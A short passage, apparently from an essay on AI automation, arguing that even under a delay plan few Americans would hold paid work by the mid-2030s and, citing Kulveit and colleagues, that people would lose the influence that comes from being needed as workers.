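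Even under this plan, only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s. Most people would already have lost the influence that comes from being needed as workers, which is what Kulveit and colleagues fear. Governments would have to find other ways to protect people's influence during the delay, or the people meant to benefit from the extra time might have little say in how to use it.
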